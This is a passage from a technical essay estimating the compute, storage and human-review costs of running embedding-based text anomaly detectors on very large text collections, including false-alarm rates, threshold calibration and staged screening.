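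That paper lists three remedies. Storing each number in 2 bytes instead of 4 halves the memory. Keeping only a sample of the references saves both memory and time, but a rare kind of normal text may then be flagged as anomalous because the sample left out all its neighbours. The third is approximate nearest-neighbour search, often done with the FAISS software library.

One approximate method sorts the references into clusters in advance. Suppose 10 million references form 10,000 clusters of about 1,000 each. The detector compares a new text with the 10,000 cluster centres, then searches only the 20 closest clusters. That takes about 30,000 comparisons instead of 10 million.

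A detector that skips clusters can miss a text's true nearest neighbour, which may lie just across a border in one of the skipped clusters. The neighbour it finds instead can only be farther away, so the error always makes the text look more anomalous. An operator can offset the average error by setting the threshold with the same approximate search, but normal texts near the borders will still cause some extra false alarms.

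Another method compresses the embeddings themselves. At 64 bytes per embedding, they take up 0.64 gigabytes instead of 41. The computed distances become less exact and can be too large or too small. This error hardly matters when the anomaly is a tax form among film reviews, but it could hide a text that is only slightly farther away than usual.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose an operator screens 10 million texts a day, 1 in 10,000 of which is anomalous, with a detector that catches 95% of the anomalies and flags 1% of normal texts. Those rates would be excellent in most of the tests described so far. Each day the detector would find 950 of the 1,000 anomalous texts but also flag about 100,000 normal ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be correct.

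If a person needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, reviewing them takes about 840 hours a day, which is full-time work for 105 people. By comparison, if the texts average 500 tokens, the model with 110 million parameters can process all 10 million texts in 46 minutes on one H100. The model with 7 billion parameters would need two H100s running all day.

The smaller the shift, the worse this gets. The next table assumes that the scores of normal and anomalous texts follow normal distributions with the same spread, and varies the gap between their averages:

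| Gap in standard deviations | AUROC | False alarms a day when catching 95% | Anomalies caught a day if the operator accepts 1,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 93,000 | 611 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 877,000 | 236 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 3.6 million | 43 |
| 1 | 76.0% | 7.4 million | 3 |

At this scale, even a detector with an AUROC of 92% either raises millions of false alarms a day or misses nearly all of the anomalies. In the top row, a stricter threshold is a reasonable compromise. Reviewers would check about 1,600 texts a day instead of 94,000 and still find 61% of the anomalies.

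The nearest-neighbour results from Baran and colleagues show a similar decline on real text, though they didn't state whether their 95% refers to anomalies or normal texts. If the detector had to catch 95% of the anomalies, it would raise 20,000 false alarms a day when the anomalies are film reviews, 3.4 million when they are tweets and 7.4 million when they are headlines from other news categories. If it had to pass 95% of normal texts, it would raise 500,000 false alarms a day in every case, and would catch 998 of the 1,000 anomalies when they are film reviews, 656 when they are tweets and 261 when they are headlines.

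A second detector can reduce the review load. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would cut the 100,000 false alarms to 1,000 and keep about 900 of the 950 true alarms. In practice the reduction would probably be smaller, because different detectors often flag the same normal texts.

False alarms matter less when nobody has to review them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filters that removed dangerous material from a language model's training data. Both versions first checked every document for blocked terms. One then used a classifier to review documents with two or more of the terms, and the other discarded those documents. The version without the classifier left the model with the least dangerous knowledge, and the model's average score on general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. Losing some harmless documents does little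 damage when plenty of others remain, but a chat service that refused as many harmless requests would annoy its users.

### Fitting and recalibrating

Fitting a detector usually takes far less compute than a large scan. Baran and colleagues trained 35 classifiers in 222 GPU-hours on an RTX 3060, a mid-range graphics card, or just over six hours per classifier. Evaluating eight detectors on those classifiers took another 124 GPU-hours. Judging by the sizes of their test sets, they evaluated about 2.2 million texts, counting each text once per classifier, so running all eight detectors took roughly 0.2 seconds per text.

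Some detectors also need little data. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 reached a high AUROC on most of their tests with only 500 safe examples.

Choosing among hundreds of embedding-detector combinations can take more work than fitting one. But Xiao and Fan found that results on different tasks follow similar patterns, so a few measurements can predict many of the others. An operator could therefore test a handful of combinations and estimate the rest, but would need labelled anomalies for the tests.

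Setting an accurate threshold can take thousands of normal texts. For a false alarm rate of 1%, an operator can score a sample of normal texts and put the threshold where 1% of them exceed it. In a sample of 1,000, only ten texts lie above the threshold. A count that small typically varies by about three from sample to sample, so the true rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. At 10 million texts a day, the difference between those rates is 60,000 alarms. With a sample of 10,000, the uncertainty falls to about a tenth of the rate.

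For a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the same precision requires a million texts. If 1 in 10,000 of those texts is anomalous, the sample contains as many anomalies as permitted false alarms, and someone has to read the highest-scoring texts to tell them apart.

The threshold also goes out of date as ordinary text changes. Suppose the scores of ordinary texts follow a normal distribution and 1% of them exceed the threshold. If their average rises by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate goes up to 3.4%, and the operator's 100,000 false alarms a day become 340,000. Moving the threshold takes almost no computing, but the operator first has to notice the change and get a recent sample of ordinary texts.

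Replacing the embedding model is more work, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. The operator has to embed all the reference texts again and set a new threshold. Embedding 10 million references of 500 tokens each takes a model with 110 million parameters about 46 minutes on one H100. Retraining a detector on new kinds of anomaly may not take much computing either, but someone has to find and label the examples.

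### Which detectors are too expensive to scale

To judge whether deep detectors need too much compute for large collections of text, we can compare a scan with training a language model. *It's All Training* cites 7.2 × 10²³ operations for training Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, that is 500,000 GPU-hours.

By this standard, removing words one at a time takes too much computing for a full scan. Even with the small classifier, scanning 10 trillion tokens this way would take about 60% as much computing as training Llama 3 8B. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it would take 39 times as much as that training. Ensembles of large models and language models that write long verdicts are also hard to justify for every text. All of these methods can still be practical for a few thousand suspicious texts.

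Ganguly and colleagues call methods that compare two language models "computationally prohibitive". That is fair for a collection of this size if each model has 7 billion parameters, since the scan would take 194,000 GPU-hours, or 39% of the compute used for training. But the total depends mainly on the size of the models. Two models the size of the smallest GPT-2 would need only about 3,400 GPU-hours, while T3 itself, which runs three embedding models with about 1.5 billion parameters in total, would need 21,000. However, the ratio did worse with GPT-2 than with Llama.

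The claim is wrong for detectors that need one run of a small model. At 1,500 GPU-hours, the scan uses 0.3% as much compute as training Llama 3 8B. At the slower speed of the FineWeb scan, it would still use less than 1%.

Storing embeddings further reduces the computation needed for repeated scans. Ten trillion tokens make 20 billion texts of 500 tokens, and their embeddings take up 31 terabytes at 768 numbers per text and 2 bytes per number. An operator who has them can compute a new Mahalanobis distance for every text with about a minute of arithmetic on one H100, although reading 31 terabytes from disk takes much longer. Xiao and Fan have released the embeddings from their benchmark, so other researchers can test detectors without running the language models. Stored embeddings don't help with perplexity or word removal, which need the text itself, and new texts still need at least one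 model run.

Probes need no extra model run when a language model already has to process the text, so they add little to the cost of a chat service. For a stored collection that no model is processing, the operator has to run the large model just to obtain the activations the probe uses.

Staged screening helps in both situations. If the small model reads all 10 trillion tokens and passes the most suspicious 1% to the model with 7 billion parameters, the total is about 2,500 GPU-hours instead of 97,000. The first stage can also be a simpler classifier such as fastText, which uses word counts and short phrases. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that fastText can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs and no GPU. However, later stages only check the texts that the first stage flags, so screening that starts with a word-based filter would miss most texts that are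 unusual only in meaning, however good the later model is.

Doubling processor speed would cut the daily scan of 10 million texts from 46 minutes to 23, but people would still have to spend 840 hours checking the alarms. To reduce those hours, the operator would have to use a detector that better separates anomalous texts from normal ones, or accept missing more anomalies.
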